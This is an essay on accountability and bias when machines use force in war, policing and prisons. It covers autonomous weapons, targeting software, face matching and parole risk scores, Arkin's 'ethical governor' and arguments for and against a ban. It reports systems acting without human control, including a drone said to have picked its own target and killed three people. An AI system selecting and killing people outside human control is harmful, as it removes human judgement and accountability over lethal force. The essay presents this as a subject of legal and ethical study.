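# Accountability and bias when machines use force in war, policing and prisons

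## What machines already do in war, policing and prisons

Armies, police forces and prison services use computers to help decide whom to attack, whom to stop and whom to keep locked up. A few of these machines are weapons that pick their own targets, but most are programs that rank suspects, compare faces or score prisoners. War, policing and prison have separate laws and histories, but each is a *coercive setting*, one in which the state may kill, injure, detain or confine a person against their will.

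An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses much the same definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains how these weapons work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or radar echoes. It strikes when the readings fit a *target profile*, the pattern of sensor or data features that the system treats as a target. The person who switched it on does not choose which object or human being will trigger the strike, and probably will not know when or exactly where it will happen. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. A landmine meets the definition, and its target profile is pressure on a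 plate.

Governments have not settled on a definition. The GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group that discusses these weapons in Geneva, has provisional wording in its *Rolling text* (2025) about weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The group treats no phrase as agreed until it has agreed the whole text. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found states still divided over definitions after more than ten years of talks.

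A *decision-support system* is software that recommends a target, suspect or risk level and leaves the formal decision to a person. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes such systems because a person still decides. Software belongs to this category whether an officer studies its recommendation for an hour or accepts it in a few seconds.

### Degrees of human involvement

Gerald Mako's essay for the Lieber Institute, *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), divides autonomy in weapons into three stages, which also apply to police and prison systems.

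At the first stage, a person approves each act. A drone's software may steer the aircraft and suggest a target, but the drone fires only when its operator authorises the strike.

At the second stage, the machine acts unless a person stops it. Warships carry rapid-fire guns that automatically detect and shoot at incoming missiles, which may arrive too quickly for a sailor to aim. A crew member watches and can stop the gun from firing.

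At the third stage, no person takes part after activation. An anti-vehicle mine works this way. According to the Ukrainian account, so did a Russian drone that chose its own target on its final approach in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and killed three people (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026).

Some weapons can be either supervised or fully autonomous, depending on how their users set them up. Mako gives the example of loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, which circle over an area and attack once certain conditions are met. Until recently, fully autonomous use was rare apart from mines. The ICRC wrote in October 2025 that human operators supervised almost all autonomous weapons in real time and that armed forces generally used them only against targets such as missiles, radars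 and warships, mostly in places without civilians. It also warned that armed forces were expanding the types of target and the situations in which they used these weapons.

### What is in use in late 2026

The most common form of battlefield autonomy in Ukraine is automatic lock-on. An operator flies a small explosive drone by video link and picks out a target on the screen. The software then visually tracks the target and steers the drone into it. Ukrainian units wanted this because Russian jamming kept cutting the radio link in the last part of the flight. According to the newsletter Trench Art, short-range drones got this guidance on a large scale from 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. The Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) observed that a drone guided this way needs no link to its operator, so jamming that link doesn't stop it.

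The ICRC does not class a drone with lock-on as an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the target. That seems right as a matter of definition, but once the link to the operator is gone, nobody can call the drone off if a bus pulls up beside the target.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software that recognises and tracks targets and navigates the last mile but typically does not find, select and attack a target on its own. Many machines at the front do less. Defense One (2026) reported that people fully control some of Ukraine's ground robots, such as those that carry supplies or evacuate the wounded, while AI products run at least part of a growing number of others.

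Russia has probably gone further. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. The evidence is indirect. In intercepted drones, Ukrainian analysts found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but no equipment that would have let an operator control them. They also saw the drones appear to select targets on their own.

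Militaries also use targeting software behind the front, on a much larger scale. The US military's Maven Smart System, which runs on technology from Palantir, is a command and intelligence platform that helps staff find targets and plan strikes. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that US and Israeli forces used its help to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran, and 13,000 within a month. The first-day figure averages more than one target every minute and a half. This gives an idea of the volume that human reviewers have to deal with, but not of how long anyone spent on each target, since many people work in parallel and may have prepared some of the strikes beforehand.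 Maven remains a decision-support system as long as a person decides whether to strike.

Police mostly use machines to watch and search, though some people have proposed arming them. People still steer most police robots and drones. An officer uses a handset to fly a quadcopter, or to drive a tracked robot up to a suspected bomb, while watching through the machine's camera. *Drones and Robots*, a guide by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, lists exceptions such as the wheeled Knightscope robots, which patrol parks and parking garages without continuous human control and collect video and other data.

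Face-matching software turns a photograph of an unknown person into a set of numbers, compares it with the numbers for stored photographs and returns the closest candidates. An officer then decides whether one of them is the right person. If the software returns an innocent person, that is a *false positive*, meaning a person or object wrongly marked as a target, a match or a danger. Watford (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, notes that American police have used face recognition, number-plate readers and predictive models for decades. AI that sorts through body-camera footage, recorded jail calls and social media posts is newer. Experts told Watford that it can review hours of video in minutes, which would let police trace someone long after a demonstration has ended.

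The least conspicuous tools are the risk scores used in prisons. A risk score estimates how likely a prisoner is to offend again or break the rules, based on facts such as age, past convictions and conduct in custody. Officials consult scores when they assign a security level or consider release. Usually a person reads the score as one item in a file, but in Louisiana a computed score can by itself keep a prisoner from being considered for parole. Such a score makes the decision, even if its makers call it decision support. Machine decisions are therefore not confined to robots, and a parole score that no one can overrule may leave less to human judgment than a bomb-disposal robot, which a person drives.

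Kimery (2026) reports in *U.S. jails expand continuous biometric monitoring as data rules lag* that wearable sensors and AI camera analysis are spreading through American correctional facilities, under inconsistent rules about consent and how long the facilities may keep the data.

### The rules that force must satisfy

In war the governing law is international humanitarian law, and three of its rules matter most here.

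*Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. They may not target civilians, except those who take a direct part in the fighting, and only while they do so. They also may not target soldiers who are surrendering or whom wounds or sickness have left defenceless. Applying the rule can take considerable interpretation. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The law still protects the thief from attack if the motive is to sell the weapons for personal gain, but not during the act if the thief is helping the enemy. The ICRC also describes a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and another about to shoulder one and fire. Their movements might look much alike to a sensor.

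*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. An attack can satisfy this rule even if some civilians may die. *Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing a less harmful method where feasible, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

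These duties fall on people. According to Blanchard and Goussac, the states in the Geneva talks affirmed in 2019 that accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The ICRC takes this to mean that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active.

Governments disagree about whether existing rules are enough to govern autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept a November 2026 conference from opening negotiations on a binding treaty. Russia argued that current law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments answered that the laws of war were not designed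 for automated targeting. An expert group will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The ICRC wants binding rules that preserve *meaningful human control*, which roughly means enough human involvement for a person to understand, limit and answer for a use of force. How much involvement this requires is disputed.

Police work under human rights law and national law, which are stricter than the law of war. Force must be *necessary*, so an officer may not use it where something milder would do, and *proportionate* to the threat. The UN's 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms permit intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. Proportionality means different things in war and policing. In war, it weighs harm to bystanders against military advantage and does not count the enemy soldier's life.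 In policing, the suspect's life counts. A machine built to meet the standard for war could therefore routinely break the one for policing. For example, a soldier may shoot an enemy combatant who is walking away, but a police officer may not shoot a thief who is walking away and threatens nobody.

Because prisoners are already in the state's power, the law gives the state extra duties towards them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to treat detained people with humanity and with respect for their dignity. Under the UN's Nelson Mandela Rules, staff may use force only in self-defence, to stop an escape or against resistance to a lawful order, and may use no more than is strictly necessary. Decisions that lengthen confinement or make it harsher also raise questions of *due process*, namely whether the prisoner learns the reasons, can reply to them and gets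 a decision from someone impartial. The protections a prisoner can demand vary with the country and with what is at stake. When the problem is a score, physical force is rarely the issue, and the main question is whether anyone has to give the prisoner a reason.

### Kinds of wrong and kinds of answer

People who argue over these machines often have different failures in mind, and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched. *Malice* is the wish to harm someone for its own sake, or out of hatred or revenge, as when a guard beats a prisoner to settle a grudge. *Bias* is a systematic tendency to err against one group of people, or to treat it worse, for reasons irrelevant to the lawful purpose. A face-matching program that produces more false matches for one ethnic group than for another is biased even if everyone who worked on it meant well. *Error* is getting the facts wrong. In CEPA's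 *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, a Ukrainian source describes targeting software that sometimes mistakes the metallic glint of a puddle for a vehicle, so operators have to double-check its locks. That mistake involves no malice and singles out no group, but it could still get a bystander killed.

The word "responsible" needs similar care. Suppose an army's drone kills a farmer because the software took a tractor for an armoured vehicle.

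- Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, perhaps a commander who knew that the software confused the two.
- Criminal guilt is narrower. A court may convict a particular person only on proof of a prohibited act and of the state of mind that the crime requires, such as intent.
- Civil liability is about compensation. The farmer's family might seek money from the manufacturer or the army, often by showing carelessness.
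- State responsibility belongs to the country itself, which may owe reparation under international law even if none of its soldiers committed a crime.

*Accountability* means being required to explain an act and to bear legal, disciplinary or financial consequences for it. It can take several forms, so a state could pay a victim's family while nobody goes to prison. A commander could also deserve blame that no court is able to establish. Writers speak of a *responsibility gap* when a machine causes a serious wrong and it would be unfair to blame any person for it. They disagree about whether such gaps exist or whether the person who deployed the machine can always answer for it. They also disagree about whether a machine that feels no anger would use force more lawfully and more evenly than soldiers, police officers and guards do now.

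## The case that machines would use force more humanely than people

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known defender of the view that machines would use force more humanely than people. The US Army Research Office funded much of his work on the question. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and that fewer civilians would die as a result.

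Arkin argues that soldiers commit crimes partly out of fear, anger and a wish for revenge, and that nobody has to build these into a machine. A machine has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. It can combine data from more sensors than a person can, and report the crimes of soldiers fighting alongside it. If this made a robot less dangerous to civilians than a soldier, he thinks it would be hard to justify sending the soldier.

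### What American troops in Iraq reported

Arkin collects explanations for war crimes from military lawyers and historians. Some involve emotion, as when heavy losses leave a unit wanting revenge, troops come to despise the enemy, or a few soldiers enjoy killing. Others, such as unclear orders, poor training and pressure for a high body count, are organisational failures that robots would not obviously fix. How much atrocity comes from emotion is disputed. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people, even with training, to obey the law in the horror of battle.

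His main evidence is a survey of American troops. The Army Surgeon General's office commissioned it at the request of the commanding general in Iraq, and the team did its work between 28 August and 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). The team mainly assessed the troops' mental health, but that year it also asked about ethics for the first time. The Associated Press reported in May 2007 that 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines responded, and that officials had picked the units that had seen the most combat.

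The table gives some of the results as Arkin lists them, with the Associated Press's figures for torture.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
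| Would report a comrade for needlessly destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About a tenth of the troops admitted mistreating non-combatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, when there was no need. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that, among the soldiers, 13% had needlessly damaged property, 6% had hit or kicked someone, and 37% had insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces. In its table, only 44% of soldiers were willing to report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent person, whereas Arkin's list implies 55%. The two may have counted missing or neutral answers differently. On either figure, many soldiers would not commit to reporting a possible murder.

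The most important result for Arkin's argument is that troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels. Troops who had lost a member of their team also reported more violations. After the results came out, General David Petraeus, the American commander in Iraq, wrote in a letter to the troops that seeing a comrade killed can "spark frustration, anger and a desire for immediate revenge" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Fight by the rules, U.S. forces are told*).

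All of this evidence is self-reported, and some troops may have hidden what they did, which would make the true rates higher. But the units were chosen for heavy combat, so they don't represent the whole army. The Mental Health Advisory Team (2008), reporting on the following year's survey, cautioned that nobody had validated the ethics questions and that there were no established norms for interpreting the answers. It also noted that attitudes predict behaviour poorly. A soldier who rejects the statement about dignity and respect may never mistreat anyone.

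The survey has a larger gap for comparing soldiers with armed robots, because none of its five questions about conduct covered unlawful killing. They covered insults, damaged property, blows, and units that modified or ignored their rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may fire). The survey is fair evidence that anger and mistreatment are correlated, but it gives no rate of wrongful deaths to compare with a machine's.

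### What a machine could do differently

Arkin argues that engineers can leave fear and anger out of a machine, and he regards vengeful or genocidal thinking as alien to artificial intelligence and likely to remain so. Such a machine would have no malice of its own, but the people giving it orders still might. In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, Arkin himself stresses that a robot soldier, like a human one, acts only in support of a mission that someone has given it.

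Stress also distorts what people see. Arkin's example is the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew mistook the plane for an attacker. Psychologists use the term "scenario fulfilment" for cases where people under pressure settle on a story and then ignore or distort whatever contradicts it. Arkin writes that a robot need not be vulnerable to this, though he is describing something engineers could achieve, not a result anyone has measured.

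The argument from self-preservation seems to me the strongest part of the case, because it does not depend on any theory of why people turn cruel. Suppose a man walks towards a checkpoint with something under his coat. A frightened guard may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot can let him come closer, and if he has a bomb, the army loses a machine. Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, holds that such machines have no inherent right of self-defence and that a commander can sacrifice them to protect civilians or friendly troops. In principle, using robots this way could prevent many checkpoint deaths without anyone solving the hard problem of teaching a machine right from wrong.

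However, the advantage depends on what the owner wants. An army with only a few expensive robots might set them to protect themselves. And when soldiers are beside the machine, holding fire puts them at risk, so there is again a reason to shoot early.

A remotely controlled robot would give the man at the checkpoint the same extra seconds, since its operator is also out of danger. Arkin replies that abuses happen even with a human operator in charge. He cites press reports that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan, and historians who think distance numbs people to killing. If he is right, removing the danger to operators is not enough to prevent abuses, because their judgement can still fail.

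The remaining advantages Arkin claims for robots concern information. Robots may carry radar that sees through walls, or acoustic and seismic sensors, and they can combine data from many sources before a person could read it. They can also watch the soldiers around them. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) suggests that their presence alone would discourage atrocities, which could matter a good deal given how many troops in Iraq would not promise to report a comrade. But these advantages are better reasons to put machines on the battlefield than to let them choose whom to kill, because a robot does not need a gun to watch soldiers or provide evidence, and its sensor data could go to a person who decides whether to fire.

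### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory also tried to build such a robot. Its central component is the *ethical governor*, software that sits between the part that proposes actions and the parts that carry them out. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) explain that they named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits.

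Formally, let ρ be the response the robot is about to make, and let U be the set of unethical lethal responses. The governor must ensure that ρ ∉ U for every response the robot carries out. If a proposed response is in U, the governor replaces it with either the null response, meaning that the robot does not fire, or an alternative outside U.

Nobody could list every member of U in advance, so the programmers write rules, each with a logical condition. *Prohibitions* come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, while *obligations*, which specify when the mission requires the robot to fire, come only from the rules of engagement. One prohibition in the prototype protects cultural property. Its condition is true when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark, and the robot may not shoot while the condition holds.

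The procedure starts only if someone has authorised lethal force, there is a military need for it and a person has assumed responsibility. The governor then applies four tests.

1. The robot must be certain enough about what the target is. If its certainty is below a set threshold, it may move or look again, but it may not fire.
2. Every prohibition must be false. A single true one blocks the attack. If the robot finds that an enemy has surrendered or is wounded, it calls friendly forces to take a prisoner.
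3. At least one obligation must be true. Otherwise the robot leaves the target alone and carries on with its mission.
4. The expected harm to civilians must be proportionate. The program searches through the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that will probably disable the target with the least damage to anything else. If the damage is still too great with the most effective weapon, it tries a weaker one. If nothing passes, the robot does not fire.

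When the governor blocks an attack, it notifies the operator and the robot's planning software, which can look for another way to carry out the mission.

The third test makes the governor stricter than the law of war in one respect. A soldier may generally attack an enemy combatant unless a rule forbids it, but Arkin's robot also needs an order to attack, so by default it does nothing.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a second component, a prototype adviser used before the mission begins. It is meant to show the people involved who is responsible for sending out a machine that can kill. Arkin does not think a robot can be a moral agent, so he believes a human must always bear that responsibility.

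The third component operates after a strike. Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, gave a robot a simulated form of guilt that alters its later behaviour. According to a New York Times report that Barker relayed in *Robotic Guilt*, the program compares the destruction it expected from a weapon with the destruction that occurred, and if the difference pushes the guilt level past a threshold, the robot stops using the weapon. The "guilt" is a number, and nobody claims that the robot feels anything. Arkin is the leading advocate of unemotional weapons, but the emotions he objects to are fear and rage, and he thinks moral emotions can help to restrain force.

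The guilt mechanism needs a reliable count of the damage, which is often hard to get after an airstrike. And because it responds to differences between the actual and forecast damage, a strike that killed ten civilians as forecast would apparently add no guilt. Only the governor's fourth test, which runs before the attack, could have prevented those deaths.

### What the prototype showed

Arkin and colleagues built the governor in MissionLab, a program for specifying and simulating robot missions, and ran it through a series of test scenarios. Such tests can show whether the software applies its rules correctly to the facts it receives, but not whether a robot on a real battlefield would get the facts right. The researchers acknowledge that accurate target recognition was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote, but they assume it will one day be possible.

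The argument depends mostly on that assumption. In the earlier example, the software mistakes a farmer's tractor for an armoured vehicle. Every later step may work perfectly. The robot finds no landmark nearby, a standing order to destroy enemy armour, and a weapon that will spare the neighbouring houses, so it fires and kills the farmer. Recognition has improved a great deal since then, but such mistakes still happen, as with the Ukrainian software that locks on to puddles. It is even harder to recognise that a person has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin lists this among the profound technical problems still to be solved.

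The fourth test also requires a number for the target's military value, which a person has to enter because no sensor can measure it. A commander who rated every target as vital would make the robot much more permissive without any change to its code.

Arkin called his results "baby-steps" and said an army could not field them. He was unsure whether the Pentagon wanted the design. He told the science writer Hyman that a researcher finishes the project, hands it in and gets "little or no feedback".

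### Better than soldiers, if not perfect

Even a working governor would make mistakes, so Arkin uses a standard that tolerates some of them, the conduct of human soldiers in similar circumstances. Lin and colleagues also accept this standard. They remark that it looks like a low standard, given how often troops break the rules, but an important one to meet.

The reasoning is hard to dismiss. If the checkpoint will be guarded either way, and soldiers would wrongly kill ten people there in a year while robots would kill four, then rejecting the robots because four is too many leaves six more people dead. Arkin goes further and suggests there might be a moral duty to use such machines. He compares them to precision-guided bombs, which he says Human Rights Watch had called morally imperative in cities. He finds it inconsistent that the organisation wanted to ban autonomous weapons before research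 had shown whether they would protect civilians better.

Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres argue that sufficiently advanced autonomous weapons could become the only ethical means of waging war, and that armies should then take people out of the fighting. Arkin instead wants robots to work alongside soldiers, partly so that societies do not forget how terrible war is.

The standard needs more detail than its defenders usually give it. Arkin sometimes measures success by obedience to the law and sometimes by the number of civilian casualties, and these can diverge because a lawful attack may kill civilians. They diverge further if machines make attacks less risky for the side using them. Suppose a robot halves the civilian deaths per attack, but the army attacks three times as often because it no longer fears losing its own people. Civilian deaths then rise by half. Arkin lists an easier resort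 to war among the objections to his view and thinks there are good answers to it, but comparing one robot with one soldier cannot settle it.

The comparison between robots and soldiers also depends on which soldiers are used, because human conduct can improve. After the 2007 survey found about as much misconduct as the first, an American commander in Iraq ordered ethics training for every soldier under his command. Officers led small groups in discussing clips from war films such as *Platoon* for 60 to 90 minutes. Warner and colleagues surveyed 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training and 421 afterwards. The share who reported needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

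The researchers had no untrained comparison group, and some soldiers may only have learned which answers their leaders wanted, although the second survey came about three months after the training. Even so, the result counts against Arkin's pessimism about what training can do. A fair test would compare the robot with well-trained troops who have good sensors, rather than with an angry platoon late in a long tour.

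Arkin expects machines to outperform soldiers "but not soon and not easily", and only in what he calls bounded morality, meaning narrow situations with few, clear rules. He has in mind wars between states, and says the technology is not a short-term goal for counterinsurgency, the kind of fighting in which the Iraq survey was done. This is a real concession, because counterinsurgency is where soldiers' anger seems to cause much of its harm, and where fighters who dress like civilians make both soldiers and machines more likely to kill the wrong person.

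Arkin has therefore supported a moratorium on deployment until the machines are proven. By 2020 he was writing that they should be banned if they could not reduce harm to civilians. He opposes a ban in advance, which he thinks would cut off the research and probably be unenforceable. He points out that popes once forbade the crossbow without much success. His argument does not support a weapon that an army fields today without having tested it against human performance.

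### Police officers and prison guards

Arkin wrote about soldiers, but he said in an interview with Weng that his group tries to make its architecture general enough for other kinds of robot. The argument that a robot need not protect itself applies to policing at least as well as to war. Police often justify a shooting by saying that the officer feared for his or her life, and sometimes the suspect turns out to have been holding only a phone. A robot has much less need to shoot first, because nobody would die if the suspect fired at it. It can wait to see what the suspect is holding.

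The law of policing allows intentional killing only to protect life. If only a machine is in danger, a lethal shot would be unlawful. A police robot would therefore have fewer lawful occasions to kill than the officer it replaced.

The argument fails when the suspect threatens somebody else. If the suspect is holding a knife to a hostage's throat, waiting can get the hostage killed, and the robot has to judge the danger just as an officer would. So in policing, the argument makes a good case for sending in a robot first, to talk, block a door or absorb a bullet, but a much weaker one for arming it. An officer could also steer the robot from a safe distance.

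A robot prison guard would not need to use force in self-defence, and it would not attack prisoners off camera to settle a grudge. It could still use too much force against a prisoner who was slow to obey if someone had set it to treat slowness as resistance.

Most machines used in prisons, however, are formulas that score prisoners. The corresponding claim for them is that a formula does not get angry and treats similar cases alike, whatever the prisoner's race. The argument that a machine has no need to protect itself does not strengthen this claim, because an official who reads a file is in no danger from the prisoner either. The strength of the claim depends on whether the data behind the formula are fairer than the people it replaces.

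## The case that force should never be handed to machines

Arkin bases his case on a forecast that robots will eventually kill fewer people wrongly than soldiers do. His opponents doubt the forecast, but many of them also hold that machines should not kill anyone even if it proves correct. Kahn (2022) calls this view "Prohibitionism" and states it in the words of the philosopher Peter Asaro, who wrote that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life".

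Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, separated the question of whether machines can choose targets as lawfully as people do from the question of whether they should, even if they can. Heyns (2017) conceded a good deal to Arkin on the first question. He accepted that robots can risk holding their fire, and he expected machines to satisfy the laws of war in more and more cases. He even thought commanders might have a duty to use technology that improves targeting, but he still wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

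Defenders of a permanent ban have mainly argued that killing by machine fails to respect the person killed, and that it may leave nobody who can fairly be blamed. A permanent ban needs grounds other than poor sensors, because that objection no longer holds once the sensors improve.

### What respect requires

Heyns objected to machines killing enemy soldiers as well as civilians. The law of war lets an attacker kill an enemy soldier, but he did not think this permission extended to machines. He started from the right to life, which forbids "arbitrary" killing, and drew on Asaro's *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) for the idea that the laws of war assume a human being will deliberate before using lethal force. On this view, people cannot give a machine the power to kill without human deliberation, because they do not have that power themselves. A killing that no person has deliberated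 about is therefore arbitrary, however accurate the weapon.

Heyns's most useful comparison is with the mandatory death penalty. Some legislatures have required judges to impose death on every convicted person who meets certain criteria. Human rights lawyers widely regard such laws as violating the right to life, because they settle the sentence before anyone has considered the particular defendant. Heyns put the people who program or activate an autonomous weapon in the same position as those legislators, because both decide in advance and in the abstract that whoever fits the criteria will die.

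This argument rests on an idea of dignity, that each person is separate and irreplaceable and that others must treat them that way. A weapon that works from a target profile treats a person as an object to destroy. Heyns admitted that people under attack in modern war seldom get a real chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity, but they get no chance at all when the attacker is a machine.

His earlier report for the United Nations, in 2013, adds that soldiers sometimes do better than the law requires, as when one spares an enemy he could lawfully shoot. Arkin's comparison leaves this out. If engineers build machines to meet the legal minimum, that mercy disappears, and a count of violations will not show the loss.

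Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that whether a killing respects dignity depends on the process behind it, so the objection to machines killing people would stand even if they never made a mistake. On this view, whoever decides must understand what a life is worth and what its loss means, and a machine cannot because it is not alive. Developers also reduce possible victims to data points long before any attack. Campaigners call this "digital dehumanisation", a phrase in the title of Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023).

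People reach the same conclusion from different traditions. Thompson Chengeta, in *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*, argues from *ubuntu*, a southern African idea that people are human through one another. Pope Leo XIV argues as a Christian. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (25 May 2026), he writes that the decision to use lethal force "must remain under effective, self-aware and responsible human control" and rules out delegating it to "opaque or automated processes" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War*, 2026). The word "opaque" may cover more than the campaigners' definition of an autonomous weapon, since an officer can formally approve a target that software recommended for reasons the officer cannot discover.

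Heyns applied the argument to confinement too. He considered it unthinkable, even under the most authoritarian government, for a computer to have the final say over a prison sentence. He would have objected even if lawyers could not tell the computer's rulings from a judge's. Louisiana's parole score comes uncomfortably close to the kind of decision he opposed, although it blocks release rather than imposing a sentence.

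These examples also suggest that people can commit the same wrong without machines. Legislators wrote the mandatory death penalty, and judges could apply it without a computer. In both cases, the wrong seems to lie in a fixed rule that nobody has the authority to set aside. Computers make such rules easier to apply and to mistake for a judgement about the individual.

### Bombs, mines and fewer deaths

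One objection to the dignity argument is that a bomb, like an autonomous weapon, does not grasp the value of life. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) cites Dieter Birnbacher among the argument's critics. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow supports a ban but takes the comparison with older weapons more seriously than most of his allies do.

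Sparrow begins with Thomas Nagel's argument that even in war we must treat other people as subjects, and that whatever a soldier intentionally does to a man must be aimed at him as someone who could recognise himself as its object. A soldier who fires at a combatant and spares the civilian beside him has acknowledged something about each of them. If a robot chooses whom to kill, it seems that nobody has related to the dead in this way.

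But this treats the robot as the killer. A robot that is not a moral agent is better understood as a weapon an officer uses to kill, and the relation Nagel wanted could hold between the officer and the people she sends it against. She does not know who they are, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates or lays a mine. If those weapons are compatible with respect, not knowing the victim cannot be enough to condemn an autonomous one.

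Opponents of autonomous weapons can accept the comparison with mines and condemn both. Heyns's UN report lists the lack of human judgement among the reasons landmines were banned. The comparison with the cruise missile is harder for them to answer, because few people call cruise missiles disrespectful. An officer can study the building at a missile's target coordinates before she launches it, whereas a commander who activates an autonomous weapon does not settle whom it will strike, where or when. But this difference is one of degree, and it shrinks if the weapon searches one small area for ten minutes. Heyns asked that someone deliberate at some point in the process leading to the attack, not that a human approve every shot. A careful commander might deliberate in this way before activating the weapon.

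Another difficulty is that the demand to consider each person individually is stricter than the law of war, which lets human soldiers shoot enemy combatants as a category. The demand fits policing much better, because there the suspect's own conduct has to justify lethal force.

Sparrow bases his own case on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime even though the dead person feels nothing, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on what people at the time consider disrespectful. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to allowing robots to kill. He infers that sending a robot to kill someone now expresses contempt for that person's humanity, regardless of what the robot can understand. He thinks this justifies a treaty, but admits that it leaves the case "much weaker than critics might prefer". If people grew used to these weapons, as they have to cruise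 missiles, the argument would lose its main premise.

Sparrow agrees with Arkin that robots might tell lawful from unlawful targets very reliably in submarine warfare, air combat or attacks on tanks in a defined area, provided they could recognise when an enemy had surrendered or been disabled. Few civilians would be at risk in these settings, so the only objection to the weapon would be that it fails to respect the enemy crew.

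Civilians at risk may prefer whatever kills fewer of them. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas favoured American drone strikes over operations by the Pakistani army, which did far more damage. Those drones had human pilots, but the same reasoning would apply to autonomous ones. Sparrow replies that such consent is coerced, because the civilians did not start the war and are choosing between two threats to their lives. He also rejects the conduct of ordinary soldiers as a standard, because an army could not excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other armies kill three.

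Because the civilians are being coerced, their preference does not justify threatening them in the first place. But the coercion is not a reason for an army that will be there anyway to ignore what they want. Heyns wanted a ban that would hold even when machines target better. In the earlier checkpoint example, such a ban would lead to six more deaths a year, which is hard to defend by appealing to the dignity of the people who will die.

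Some opponents answer that the robots' toll would not stay so low. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that autonomous killing dehumanises those who carry it out as well as their victims, and that it erodes moral restraint. If so, armies with these weapons would gradually become more willing to kill. This may be true, but it is a prediction about conduct that evidence could refute, and opponents who rely on it give up the claim that the machine's results do not matter.

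### Nobody to blame

Andreas Matthias introduced the responsibility gap in "The Responsibility Gap", a 2004 paper about learning machines in general. He began with the ordinary rule for machines that do not learn. If a machine breaks down, we blame the manufacturer, and if somebody misuses it, we blame the operator. Both judgements assume *control*, meaning that the person knew enough about what the machine would do and could have made it do something else.

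Matthias argued that learning removes this control in steps. In a traditional program, an engineer can find the rule that produced a mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, which may contain no such rule. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use reduces control further, because its behaviour keeps changing after it leaves the factory and some of its errors are part of how it learns. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

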